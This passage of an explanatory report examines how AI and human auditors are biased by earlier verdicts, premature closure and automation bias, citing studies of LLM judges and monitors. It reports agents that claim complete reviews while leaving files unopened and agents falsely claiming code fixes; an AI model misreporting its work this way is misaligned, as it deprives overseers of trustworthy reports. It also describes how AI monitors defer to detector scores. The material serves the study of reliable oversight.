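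- The prompt added that the text was a revision.
- The prompt added that the text was a revision, the number of the attempt, and an earlier score.

The earlier score was a random number below 3.99, so it was always a failing score and was unrelated to the text. Each model judged each text 100 times in each condition at each of four randomness settings, and 185,271 of the 192,000 attempts produced a usable score. The table compares the third condition with the first.

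| Model | Average change in score | Change in share of passes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight models, all but Llama 3.1 8B, gave lower scores by more than chance would explain. The drop was tiny for Gemma and Llama 3.3 70B. Llama 3.2 3B is the most biased model by Cohen's d because its scores vary so little, but Claude's scores fell almost three times as far.

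The researchers found that the score also fell in 50 of the 60 combinations of model and text whose normal score was between 3 and 4.5. This suggests that the scores didn't fall only because most of the texts were fairly good and their scores had little room to rise.

Code review was the least affected kind of task, with an average drop of 0.05, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other three. The smaller drop is mildly encouraging for AI audits, since reading logs is more like reviewing code than judging a story. Perhaps a fault in code gives the judge something definite to check, but the experiment didn't test that explanation, and the models varied most on this task.

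The size of the earlier score sometimes made no difference. GPT-4.1 gave one story a perfect 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when told that the text was a revision, and about 4.36 when also shown an earlier score, whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. Anchoring should produce a lower score after 1.0 than after 3.9, so the model seems more likely to have responded only to the sign that the text had failed before. On a summary, however, the same model's score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score, as anchoring predicts. Both effects may occur, depending on the task.

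The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the score, because the third condition added the attempt number and changed the layout of the prompt. Some of the drop may come from telling the judges that this was the fourth attempt. The judges also had no information showing that the score was random, and a person who hears that a colleague failed an earlier draft might reasonably become a little more critical. But the task was to score the text in front of the judge, which was identical in every condition.

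The 185,271 scores cover only 20 texts, so they are limited evidence of how a model would treat other texts, even though repeating a judgment 100 times measures its treatment of a single text precisely. The judges are also much less capable than the strongest models of late 2026. Because every earlier score was a fail, the results don't show whether a model would pass a poor system that had wrongly passed its previous review, which is the more serious danger in an audit.

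### A wrong label from an earlier reviewer

The best evidence on that danger comes from 441 messages that Infobip's researchers took from a system for checking marketing campaigns. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting from the approved campaign, or prohibited. An older model, Llama 3 8B, had also labelled them and was right about half the time. GPT-4.1 then reviewed the messages again.

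Llama had mislabeled 222 of the messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of these (21.6%) when it judged them without seeing Llama's label, but only 25 (11.3%) when the prompt included that label. Saying that the message was a revision, without giving the label, made almost no difference.

The researchers took the 219 messages that Llama had labelled correctly and replaced each label with a wrong one chosen at random. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these messages fell from 76.3% without a label to 68.5% with the wrong one. It had judged 167 of them correctly without a label, and it switched to the assigned wrong label on 17 of those (10.2%). A few of the 17 might have changed on a second reading anyway, and the researchers had no repeat run to rule this out. GPT-4.1's rate of agreement with the assigned wrong label across all 219 messages is a safer measure, and it rose from 11.4% to 18.7%.

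These figures allow a rough estimate of the copying rate in the double-counting example. If GPT-4.1 copied the earlier label in a share c of cases and otherwise judged as usual, then:

corrections with the label = (1 − c) × corrections without it

For Llama's own mistakes, 11.3 = (1 − c) × 21.6, which gives c = 0.48, so the assumption that a second reviewer copies half the time is plausible. For the random wrong labels, the same calculation gives a c of only about 0.1.

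The gap between those two rates has at least two plausible causes. Llama's mistakes were probably more believable than random labels, which are often absurd. The messages Llama got wrong were also harder, since GPT-4.1 scored low on them even without a label, and a model may rely more on an earlier answer when it is unsure. The Spanish auditors likewise followed the earlier opinion mainly when the accounts were ambiguous. Under either explanation, experiments with random labels understate the problem, because the mistakes a real reviewer inherits are likely to be more believable and to occur on harder cases.

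Even this is indirect evidence about undeserved clean verdicts, because the results combine messages wrongly labelled "compliant" with messages labelled with the wrong offence. A wrong "compliant" might be more or less persuasive than a wrong "prohibited".

### Step-by-step reasoning and a warning

The same researchers tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. The first was an instruction to analyse each criterion separately, with evidence, before giving a verdict. The second was a warning to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and anything else about revisions. They tested both on a single summary and on the campaign messages. Each cell shows the result without the earlier verdict, then with it.

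| Measure | Ordinary prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the summary | 4.25 → 3.82 | 4.46 → 3.83 | 4.50 → 4.04 |
| Llama's mistakes corrected | 21.6% → 11.3% | 36.9% → 22.5% | 29.7% → 22.5% |
| Accuracy on messages Llama got right | 76.3% → 68.5% | 68.0% → 62.6% | 74.4% → 74.4% |

On the summary, neither remedy helped. The drop grew from 0.43 to 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning and was 0.46 with the warning. When the prompt contained the earlier score, the warning raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.82 to 4.04, above the pass mark, because it made the model more generous in general. A test that used only those prompts would have wrongly suggested that the warning helped. With the warning, the size of the earlier score no longer mattered, but including one still lowered the result.

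The warning worked better on the messages. Random wrong labels no longer reduced accuracy, although the margin of error is about five points either way. But GPT-4.1 still corrected fewer of Llama's own mistakes when it saw the old label. Step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4.1 more likely to disagree with Llama, so it corrected more mistakes but also changed more correct answers to wrong ones. The old label still influenced it.

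An auditor can't tell from these results whether a warning will work on a set of agent transcripts. The researchers recommend leaving the earlier verdict out of the prompt where the workflow allows. Human auditors hardly have this option, because a returning auditor remembers last year's conclusion.

### When the system has changed

The arithmetic so far assumes that both reviews examine the same system. That simplification is tolerable in financial audits. A company's accounts change every year, but one year's closing balances are the next year's opening balances, and a ten-year loan usually keeps the same terms from one year to the next.

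An AI system offers much less continuity. Between two annual audits, a developer may retrain the model, loosen a safeguard, rewrite the standing instructions or connect a new tool, all without changing the product's name. Any of these changes can alter how the model behaves on questions that seem unrelated to it. Last year's verdict may therefore have been right when it was given but no longer apply to the system in use.

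Suppose an update to the 840 systems that passed the first review introduces a defect into one in ten of the sound ones and repairs none of the defective ones. This rate is invented. The number of defective systems rises from 30 to 111. The table gives the chance that a system is defective after a second clean verdict.

| How often the second reviewer copies | Same system | Updated system |
|---|---|---|
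| Never | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| Half the time | 2.5% | 9.4% |
| Always | 3.6% | 13.2% |

Copying half the time roughly doubles the risk in both columns. For updated systems, that means an extra 4.6 defective systems in every hundred that pass, compared with 1.3 before the update. Even when the reviews are independent, the risk after an update stays above 1.2%, because only one of the two reviews looked at the current version. The old review still has some value, but less than a reader might assume from its date and signature. Without any review, 19% of the updated systems would be defective.

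The experiment with risk ratings supports the same conclusion. Last year's rating was a good guide to the five risks that had stayed the same and a bad guide to the other 14, so the reviewer needs to know what has changed before deciding what to keep. In the weapons test, last year's check of the answer key still holds if the 300 questions and their answers are unchanged, but the rating of the test equipment doesn't if the developer has since replaced the search tool. The developer will normally supply the list of changes, so the reviewer should compare it with both years' configuration files and logs before relying on it.

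## Settling on an explanation too early

Even a reviewer that disregards the developer's figure, the developer's explanation and last year's verdict can settle on a wrong explanation of its own. Premature closure means accepting an explanation before testing the plausible alternatives. The explanation may be right, but the reviewer had no good reason to stop looking, and the same habit will produce a wrong answer on some other file.

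### A safety score that rose by 12 points

Suppose a developer measures how often its model refuses harmful requests. Last year's version refused 70% of 1,000 requests, and this year's refused 82%. Between the two measurements, the developer gave the model more safety training and replaced the LLM judge that counts refusals. The new judge counts any answer that opens with a warning as a refusal, even if harmful instructions follow. The developer still has last year's answers, and scoring them with the new judge would also give 82%, which would show that the change of judge accounts for the whole rise.

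A reviewer could miss this because of premature closure or for three other reasons that people often confuse with it.

| Problem | What the reviewer does | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Premature closure | Thinks of the safety training, finds it plausible and writes the report | A second explanation to test |
| Confirmation bias | Keeps working, but only looks for signs that the training succeeded | A check that could prove the explanation wrong |
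| Premature sign-off | Records that it re-scored last year's answers when it didn't | Comparing the report with a log of the work |
| Running out of time or context | Plans to re-score the answers but reaches its limit first | A larger budget, or a report that lists the unfinished check |

Running out isn't an error of judgment if the reviewer reports it. Confirmation bias is harder to notice than premature closure because the reviewer may do a great deal of work. It could read hundreds of this year's refusals and find them firm and well worded, which is what one would expect whether the training or the judge caused the rise. The value of a check depends on how differently it would turn out under the two explanations:

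new odds = old odds × (chance of the finding if training caused the rise ÷ chance of the finding if the judge did)

Suppose a batch of refusals would look good 95% of the time under the first explanation, training, and 90% of the time under the second. Finding that the batch looks good multiplies the odds in favour of training by only 1.06. Suppose also that re-scoring last year's answers has a 2% chance of giving a result of 82% under the first explanation and a 95% chance under the second. Getting that result would divide the odds by nearly 50.

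### The first list of causes

The auditors in the gross-profit experiment by Pike and colleagues received a list of possible causes, but auditors usually have to think of their own. *The Impact of an Auditor's Initial Hypothesis on Subsequent Performance* (Joseph, Heiman-Hoffman and Moser, 1995) describes earlier research which found that auditors tend to start with errors that occur often. This is sensible, but it leaves out unusual causes.

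In *A Note on the Interdependence between Hypothesis Generation and Information Search*, Asare and Wright (2003) had 102 auditors carry out analytical procedures. Some auditors inherited a list of possible causes that included the true one, some inherited a list without it, and the rest wrote their own. Some then received evidence on a range of likely causes, including the true one, much as a standard audit programme would provide. The others chose what evidence to look for.

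Among auditors whose list included the right answer, those who searched for evidence themselves performed worse than those who were given the balanced evidence. The first group repeatedly tested causes that weren't errors and cut their search short.

Among auditors who received the balanced evidence, those with an incorrect list performed worse. When they read evidence about a cause that wasn't on their list, they failed to add it. This is more worrying than a careless search, for which a standard programme of checks is an obvious remedy. In the refusal example, a programme might require the reviewer to re-score last year's answers, but a reviewer that had never considered the judge as a possible cause could see the 82% and not know how to interpret it.

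Training can improve the list of explanations an auditor considers. In *Training Auditors to Perform Analytical Procedures Using Metacognitive Skills*, Plumlee, Rixom and Rosman (2015) taught one group of junior auditors to think of explanations first (divergent thinking) and then eliminate the infeasible ones (convergent thinking). A second group learned only divergent thinking, and a control group learned neither skill. Training in divergent thinking alone produced more and better explanations. Training in both improved the explanations further and made auditors more likely to think of the correct one and choose it.

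SF Magazine's *Improving Critical Thinking Skills* describes the elimination step as asking whether an explanation also accounts for things that were normal, and whether it leaves something unusual unexplained. An explanation that fails either test needs to be changed or discarded. If the extra refusals in the example are nearly all answers that open with a warning, "more safety training" fails the second test because it doesn't explain why other kinds of refusal didn't increase. The magazine estimates that the full training takes about four hours, including practice and feedback.

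Marley found that memory aids also helped auditors propose and select the cause of an unexpected fluctuation. Auditors may therefore know of the right cause but not think of it when they need it. This is some reason to expect better lists from a language model, which can write out dozens of possible causes.

### How models choose what to test

In Peter Wason's classic 1960 experiment on confirmation bias, participants learned that 2-4-6 fit a hidden rule and proposed other three-number sequences to find out what the rule was. Someone who guessed "even numbers that go up by two" might try 8-10-12 and be told that it fits. But the real rule was any three increasing numbers, so 8-10-12 fits both the rule and the guess. Trying 3-7-20, which fits only the rule, would show that the guess was wrong.

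Six of Wason's 29 participants named the right rule at their first attempt. On average, these six ran 1.79 tests that contradicted their current guess for every test that fitted it, compared with 0.24 among participants whose first answer was wrong.

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this game with eleven model configurations, each playing 80 games of up to 45 turns. Every configuration proposed more tests that fitted its guess than tests that contradicted it. The ratio of contradicting to fitting tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, and configurations with higher ratios generally found the rule more often.

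Switching reasoning on for Qwen3-32B raised its success rate from 33% to 41%, but its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14, so it got better at the game without trying harder to prove itself wrong. Telling models what kind of test to run helped more. When Jhaveri and colleagues told models to make each new sequence the opposite of the last one in some respect, all eleven configurations did at least as well as before, and nearly all did better. Averaged over this instruction and a similar one, the success rate rose from 42% to 56% for models with reasoning on. The results for models without reasoning were mixed.

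The ratio is an imperfect measure of bias. If the true rule is narrower than the guess, a test that fits the guess can still show that the guess is wrong. The hidden rules in the game were generally broad, which makes tests that contradict the guess more useful, but an auditor can't assume that the cause of a safety score is also broad. It is more useful for a reviewer to ask whether the result would differ if another explanation were true.

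Both people and models can learn better habits. Sellier et al. (2019) found that in a decision case, trained people were 29% less likely than untrained people to choose an inferior solution that confirmed the hypothesis. After Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on games it had played under the "opposites" instruction, the model also became better at correcting its mistakes in mathematics. With five retries, it solved 60% of one set of competition problems, up from 33% before the training. Neither study involved an audit, but both suggest that the habit isn't limited to one kind of task.

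### Conclusions without enough evidence

In some files, the reviewer shouldn't accept any explanation. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) tested a simple version of this problem by removing the correct option from 250 medical exam questions and telling five models to choose the best answer or abstain if none was appropriate. The models still chose an answer about 70% of the time on average, from 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 81% for Claude Opus 4.7. A prompt encouraging them to abstain when uncertain lowered the average to about 48%.

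The models were more careful when a case sounded dangerous. Handler and colleagues also gave the models open-ended questions that physicians had judged to lack necessary context. The models answered inappropriately on between 73% and 96% of the questions that seemed low-risk, but only 5% to 36% of the urgent ones. This could matter for AI audits, because an improved safety score gives a reviewer no obvious reason for alarm. All five models are at least a generation old, so the rates may be lower now.

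Unlike someone answering an exam question, an investigator has to decide what to read and when to stop. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) tests how models handle this, using real investigations of transport accidents, chemical accidents and vehicle defects. The model starts with a few pieces of evidence and a list of neutral titles for the rest. It can request up to 12 items per turn for 15 turns, then either closes the case with a cause or leaves it open and names what is missing. The official investigators could not determine the cause in 41 of the 64 main test cases.

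Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the official finding in 84% of the 64 cases, but it closed 17 of the 41 that should have stayed open. In one of those 17, a small aircraft hit trees after failing to climb. A later test found a weak engine cylinder, but nobody had supervised the test and the maintenance records were unavailable. Gemini closed the case even though it had written that the precise reason for the cylinder's condition could not be determined.

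Bi and colleagues tested whether models closed cases because of the evidence. They took 23 cases with a known cause and removed the items that the conclusion depended on. For comparison, they removed the same number of other items. The table shows how often each model still closed the case.

| Model | Without the other items | Without the key items |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 93% |
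| Qwen3.5-9B | 93% | 87% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on model investigations | 52% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 83% | 35% |

Gemini's answers hardly changed when the evidence for its conclusion was removed. The remaining evidence may have been enough in some cases, but that is unlikely to explain a 93% closure rate. GPT-6 Sol's answers changed substantially, so premature closure isn't inevitable in a capable model. But its result probably looks better than it should, because Bi and colleagues defined the key items as those GPT-6 Sol had cited earlier and ran it only once per case.

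Training made the small Qwen model more restrained about closing cases. It left 93.5% of the undetermined cases open but closed only 45% of the cases it should have closed. A second round of training, which rewarded only correct decisions about whether to close a case, raised that 45% to 81%, and the model still left 85% of the undetermined cases open. But it also became less sensitive to the removal of key evidence, and the share of its answers that addressed alternative explanations fell from 38% to 17%.

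Accuracy can be a misleading basis for choosing a reviewer. After the second round, the model's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on the two kinds of case) was 83.3%. A rule that ignored the evidence and used only the agency each case came from would have scored 83.0%, because some agencies determine the cause far more often than others. An AI reviewer could similarly look well calibrated just by learning which developers' claims usually turn out to be correct.

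Running the reviewer several times doesn't solve the problem either. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) had an older model, Llama-3.1-70B, research each of 100 questions ten times. On 21 of the 94 questions they could analyse, it gave the same answer in at least six of the ten runs but was nearly always wrong. Its internal states were about as similar across those runs as across runs on questions it answered correctly. Agreement between runs shows that the model has settled on an answer, which can happen before it has found the right evidence.

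### The order of the evidence

If reviewers settle on the first explanation they see, early evidence should count for more than late evidence. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of order with six simplified Polish criminal cases. Each case had an incriminating half and an exonerating half, presented in either order. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 each rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10 in 720 trials, with no memory between trials. Human ratings came from an earlier experiment with 120 people, including judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers.

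Half of the design had a single verdict at the end, and the other half also had one after the first part. The table shows how much higher the average final guilt rating was when the incriminating part came last.

| Reader | Final verdict only | With an intermediate verdict |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

All the differences are positive, so both people and models showed recency, the opposite of what early commitment would produce. The two can still occur in the same reviewer, because premature closure does harm by ending the search early, and this experiment made everyone read both halves.

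Forgetting can't be the whole explanation for recency, since both models had the entire case in their context windows. Even so, GPT-4o was more affected than people when it gave only a final verdict. GPT-5.2 came much closer to ignoring the order.

People who gave an intermediate verdict were influenced more by the second half of the evidence, not less. In GPT-4o, giving an intermediate verdict raised the final guilt rating in both orders, by 0.70 points when the exonerating half came last and by 1.27 when the incriminating half did. GPT-5.2's rating rose only when the incriminating half came last, by 0.33 points. An auditor who asks a model for a running risk rating after each document could therefore get a different final rating from one who asks only at the end.

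Bessis and colleagues tried three prompts as remedies. Telling the model to take its time and reason carefully reduced GPT-4o's order effect by 0.32 points but didn't reliably change GPT-5.2's. Telling it to be ready to justify its verdict increased GPT-5.2's order effect by 0.39 points. Giving it the role of a legal expert didn't reliably change the order effect in either model. In GPT-5.2, the expert and justification prompts also increased the effect of the intermediate verdict.

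The models had to answer with only a number, so these results don't show what would happen if they wrote out their reasoning first. A more direct safeguard is to have fresh sessions read the contents of each file in different orders, and then to investigate any file where their verdicts differ.

### Checks that nobody did

Premature sign-off means that an auditor records a step as done without doing it, perhaps to stay within a time budget. Language models can also report work as complete when it isn't, and researchers have measured this on tasks that resemble assurance.

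In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five file-review jobs, including a security audit and a decision on whether to release a payment service. The researchers had planted defects in the files. They compared each agent's final report with the record of what it had opened, counting a file as opened if the agent saw at least one line unique to that file. The results cover 1,140 runs.

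| What happened | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

When agents left files unopened, their reports were misleading 80.4% of the time. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents that disclosed that they had left files unopened missed the most defects, but their readers knew the review was incomplete.

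All the files for each job fitted within every model's context window, so running out of context doesn't explain these results. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look complete without checking whether the model did the work, but they didn't test this. If they are right, this training has the same effect on models as a deadline has on auditors. Requiring six of the models to delegate work to other agents led them to open more files, but at least 83% of each model's remaining incomplete reviews were still misleading.

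The rates shouldn't be applied to every review. There were only five jobs, and the researchers made them demanding, with large, scattered sets of files, because smaller sets didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the jobs mainly by testing Claude Opus. But real safety files are often large and scattered too.

Agents also make false claims in real use. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) reports on ten cases where agents in a working system claimed to have fixed faults in its code. Four of the claims failed a mechanical check of the code they named and the place where the program was supposed to use it. Ten claims are too few to give a reliable rate.

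Auditors have an advantage when the reviewer is a model, because they can keep a complete record of the files it opened. In Smyth and colleagues' experiment, agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time if they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% of the time otherwise. A simple program that lists unopened files would therefore catch many worthless assurances, but not those from a reviewer that opened every file and drew the wrong conclusion.

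### Whether a longer list helps

One could argue that premature closure is mainly a human problem. A tired auditor might stop after three possible causes, while a model can list a dozen in seconds. But the true cause has to be both on the list and among the causes that the reviewer tests:

chance of testing the true cause = chance that the list includes it × chance of testing it once listed

A model can list possible causes better than an auditor and still be less likely to test the true one, if it tests too few of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an auditor's list of three causes includes the true one half the time. If the auditor tests all three, the chance of testing the true cause is 50%. A model's list of 12 includes the true cause 90% of the time, but if the model tests only three, chosen at random, its chance is 0.9 × 3 ÷ 12, or 22.5%. If it tests all 12, its chance is 90%.

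The evidence suggests models are weaker at testing explanations than at listing them. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a research agent running on Qwen3.7-max that stated a hypothesis, rejected an alternative and specified what would prove the hypothesis wrong. It then stopped after about 65 seconds without running any tests.

When Bi and colleagues asked the untrained Qwen model to keep a record of each hypothesis and how the evidence affected it, the model still closed most of the undetermined cases. Training on examples that contained such a record worked better. Removing the key evidence lowered the closure rate of a model trained this way by 26 points, compared with 9 points for a model trained on the same investigations without the record. The difference is uncertain because there were only 23 cases.

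A longer list of possible causes is therefore useful if the reviewer must name a check for each one and say what result would rule it out. In the refusal example, the check for "the new judge counts differently" is to re-score last year's answers with the new judge. If no check is required, the cause may appear in the report only as something the reviewer considered.

No experiment seems to have tested this on an assurance file. Repeating Asare and Wright's design with both auditors and models would test it. Each reviewer would investigate the 12-point rise with no list of causes, a list of three that includes the new judge, a list of three that omits it, or a list of 12 that includes it. Half would choose their own checks and half would receive a fixed set, all with the same budget. The main result would be how often reviewers who chose their own checks re-scored last year's answers. If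 that rate was no higher with the list of 12 than with the list of three that includes the new judge, the extra alternatives would have added nothing to the investigation.

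## Trusting automated tools too much or too little

A program that lists the files an agent never opened can expose an incomplete review, but only if the auditor acts on the list. Auditors can trust such tools too much or too little. Those with automation bias accept a tool's output even when available evidence contradicts it, while those with algorithm aversion give the output less weight than they would if it came from a person.

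Suppose an auditor checks the 300 weapons questions with a scanner that counts crashed runs. The scanner finds none, but the auditor has already seen 20 empty search results in the logs. Writing "no crashes" anyway would be automation bias. It would be algorithm aversion to dismiss a scanner's report of 126 crashes as a software glitch but believe the same count from a colleague.

Overall accuracy can hide automation bias, because an auditor who always accepts a scanner's result will be right 90% of the time if the scanner is. A researcher needs to test for automation bias on cases where the tool is wrong, and for aversion to the tool on cases where it is right.

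A language-model reviewer uses automated tools when it reads the output of scanners and classifiers, and it is itself a tool for the auditors who read its findings.

### Auditors who discount a correct tool

In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) gave auditors evidence, from either the audit firm's AI system or a human specialist, that contradicted management's estimate of a complex item. Auditors who got the evidence from the AI proposed smaller adjustments to management's figure, particularly when management had used relatively objective inputs. Distrusting the AI led them to accept more of the client's number, even though such distrust might sound like professional scepticism.

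Experienced auditors may distrust AI partly because it threatens their standing. *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which highly experienced auditors first ranked their professional skills. Most put analytical thinking near the top, and data analytics and IT near the bottom. The auditors then wrote about the importance of either their strongest or their weakest skills before assessing a discount rate that made the client's accounts look better. A valuation specialist always warned that the rate was aggressive, but the specialist's reliance on AI varied.

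Auditors who had written about their weakest skills gave less weight to a specialist's advice when it relied heavily on AI, and rated the specialist as less competent. Those who had written about their strongest skills did not. In a second experiment, auditors who had thought about their strengths gave AI-based advice more weight than a neutral group did.

That last result is good news only if the advice is right, as it was in every version of the experiment. The confident auditors may have judged the advice better, or they may have become easier to persuade. Researchers could test this with a version in which the specialist's AI makes a mistake that the auditor could spot.

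In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters predict that auditors who hand work to generative AI will be less motivated and make worse judgments later in the audit. In the planned experiments, auditors either do a loan-loss task themselves or prompt a model to do it. Junior auditors then answer questions about their motivation, and more senior ones make a further audit judgment. The paper is a registered-report proposal, which fixes the hypotheses and methods before data collection, so it reports no findings.

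### What decides the direction

A tool's record of false alarms affects how much auditors trust it. *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions* (Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues, 2020) examines how auditors respond to red flags from analytics tools, and describes false positives and consistent rewards for scepticism as having opposing effects. It is reasonable for auditors to take flags somewhat less seriously after many false alarms. If 95 of a tool's last 100 flags led nowhere, the next one deserves less alarm than a flag from a tool that is usually right. But auditors make a mistake when they stop checking flags that are still worth the time.

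How auditors respond to a tool also depends on who built it. Xiaoxing Li, Anna Gold and colleagues gave 173 audit practitioners a case in which a data analytic test turned up a possible sign of fraud, according to AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*. Auditors who had inherited the test from someone else did less about the red flag than those who had developed it. The abstract, reproduced by North Carolina State University (2025), attributes this to a weaker sense of ownership. Most auditors who use a firm-wide AI tool will also have inherited it.

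Some influences on how much auditors trust a tool have little to do with its accuracy. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, argue that auditors use the source, human or machine, as a shortcut when they are not thinking hard about the evidence itself. Gies College of Business (2025) reports on a study by Jenny Ulla and Benjamin Commerford in which a firm's description of how adaptable its AI is changed how much people relied on it. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, add that reluctance to follow algorithms depends heavily on context.

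Fear of losing a career to automation and pride of ownership shouldn't affect a language model. But a model may respond as readily as an auditor does to a label naming the source, a description of the tool or a list of its past errors, because these are all text. Whether a model trusts a tool therefore probably depends largely on the prompt, and also on whether the model can read the underlying evidence well enough to disagree.

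### A judge inside a cryptocurrency monitor

Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Makes the Decision?*, tested both influences in a system that looks for illegal Bitcoin transactions. The system has six main parts:

1. One detector gives each transaction a risk score between 0 and 1, and another scores the wallets linked to it.
2. An investigator agent gathers evidence with a limited number of tool calls.
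3. A compliance agent looks up relevant passages of regulation.
4. An LLM judge reads the score, the evidence and the regulations, then gives a verdict with reasons.
5. A gate, which is another model call, cancels the judge's flag if the regulations it cites don't support it.
6. A fixed rule flags the transaction anyway if a linked wallet scores at least 0.90.

To find out which part of the system determines its decisions, Chaughule and colleagues first ran 120 cases with the judge, the gate and the wallet rule switched on and off in every combination. They then averaged how much each part changed the probability of a flag. The full system flagged a case with probability 0.587, of which the wallet rule contributed 0.554, the judge 0.119 and the gate −0.087. The judge added flags only on lawful transactions, so all of them were false alarms, and the gate removed most of them. Someone who read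 the judge's explanation and its citations would attribute the flags to the judge, when they came mostly from the wallet rule.

They then tested the judge alone on 76 bundles of evidence. Twenty-four were invented cases with known answers. Another 28 came in matched pairs that differed only in the decisive facts, with one bundle breaking a money-laundering rule and the other complying with it. The other 24 were real transactions with anonymous features, which are numbers whose meaning the dataset doesn't disclose.

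Each judge received the same evidence twice, once with a score of 0.10 and once with 0.90. The system's own prompt told the judge to match its verdict to a risk tier derived from the score. A neutral prompt described the score as an uncertain estimate. The table shows how many percentage points the share of flagged cases rose when only the score changed.

| Judge | Explicit facts, system's prompt | Explicit facts, neutral prompt | Anonymous features, system's prompt | Anonymous features, neutral prompt |
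|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 48 | 100 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86 | 9 | 100 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 42 | 10 | 100 | 0 |

The score alone decided every verdict when the models were given the system's prompt and anonymous features. It had little effect when they were given the neutral prompt and explicit facts, except on the smallest Llama. Qwen2.5 14B flagged none of the anonymous transactions at either score, so its zero is not evidence of independence.

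The results with the system's prompt are hard to call a bias, since the judge was partly following an instruction. Following the score on anonymous features is not unreasonable either. Given one illegal and one lawful transaction, the detector ranks them correctly about 87% of the time, and the judge has no readable evidence to weigh against the score. Automation bias, by definition, requires some available evidence that contradicts the tool.

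In the matched cases, Chaughule and colleagues showed judges wrong scores, low for a case that broke the rules and high for one that complied. Llama 3.1 8B with the system's prompt, the combination in use, followed the wrong score in 96% of its verdicts. Qwen2.5 14B did so in 42% and Llama 3.1 70B in 16%. These are all old models, so the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better on explicit facts. But skill at reading evidence doesn't help when the evidence is unreadable. Llama 70B, the best judge of explicit facts under the system's prompt, still followed the score on every anonymous transaction, even with the neutral prompt.

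A judge that copies the detector in those cases does no harm by itself, but a regulator who sees both a high score and the judge's verdict may count one opinion as two, much as a reader can count last year's verdict twice.

### Why hiding the score failed

In a second design, Chaughule and colleagues hid every score from the judge, ran the wallet rule separately, and sent disagreements to a person. Llama 3.1 8B then flagged all 120 cases, which suggests that its earlier verdicts had depended on the score.

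Qwen2.5 14B seemed to do better at first. It flagged 75% of samples from the eight illegal transactions, but it also flagged 72% of samples from lawful transactions with high hidden scores and 37% from lawful transactions with low ones. The judge couldn't see the scores, and both of these groups were lawful, so the difference between them needs another explanation.

The investigator agent had seen the scores while gathering the evidence, and it worked differently on high-scoring transactions. Those differences remained in the file after the scores were removed. Chaughule and colleagues could tell high-scoring lawful cases from low-scoring ones with an accuracy of 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing, from features such as the number of wallet lookups, the number of tool errors and whether the investigator had run out of steps. When they shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to 0.49, as expected.

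The score also affected the choice of regulations. On the matched cases, the system's searches found 14% of the passages specific to the case, compared with 52% for searches based on the facts. The system's searches also returned the same passages for the guilty and innocent versions.

The same thing could happen with the developer's own figures. If one session picks 50 transcripts after reading that the model scored 18%, it may choose clear failures. A fresh session that marks those transcripts without seeing the 18% will still get a low score. So whoever selects the evidence and whoever marks it both have to form a view before seeing the developer's score.

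In a separate test with the score line removed, Llama 3.1 8B could barely tell illegal transactions from lawful ones, flagging 89% of the former and 87% of the latter. A designer who wants an independent second opinion needs a judge that can assess the evidence without the score, and this system did not have one for these transactions.

### Faulty tools and unused ones

The wrong-score test is a faulty-tool experiment, because the researchers knew the right answer and made the tool contradict it. Without that kind of control, researchers can easily mistake other failures for deference to the tool.

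Chaughule and colleagues also examined OCR-APT, a system in which a detector picks out suspicious groups of events on a computer network and a language model writes a report on each. They gave the model 26 groups, 18 of them harmless, and it reported all 26 as attacks. It still called every group malicious after the researchers removed the alert wording and asked it to choose between "malicious" and "benign", so blind trust in the detector doesn't seem to explain the result. The model seems to have been unable to tell the groups apart. The researchers used a small Llama model instead of the one the system's designers used, so the original may do better.

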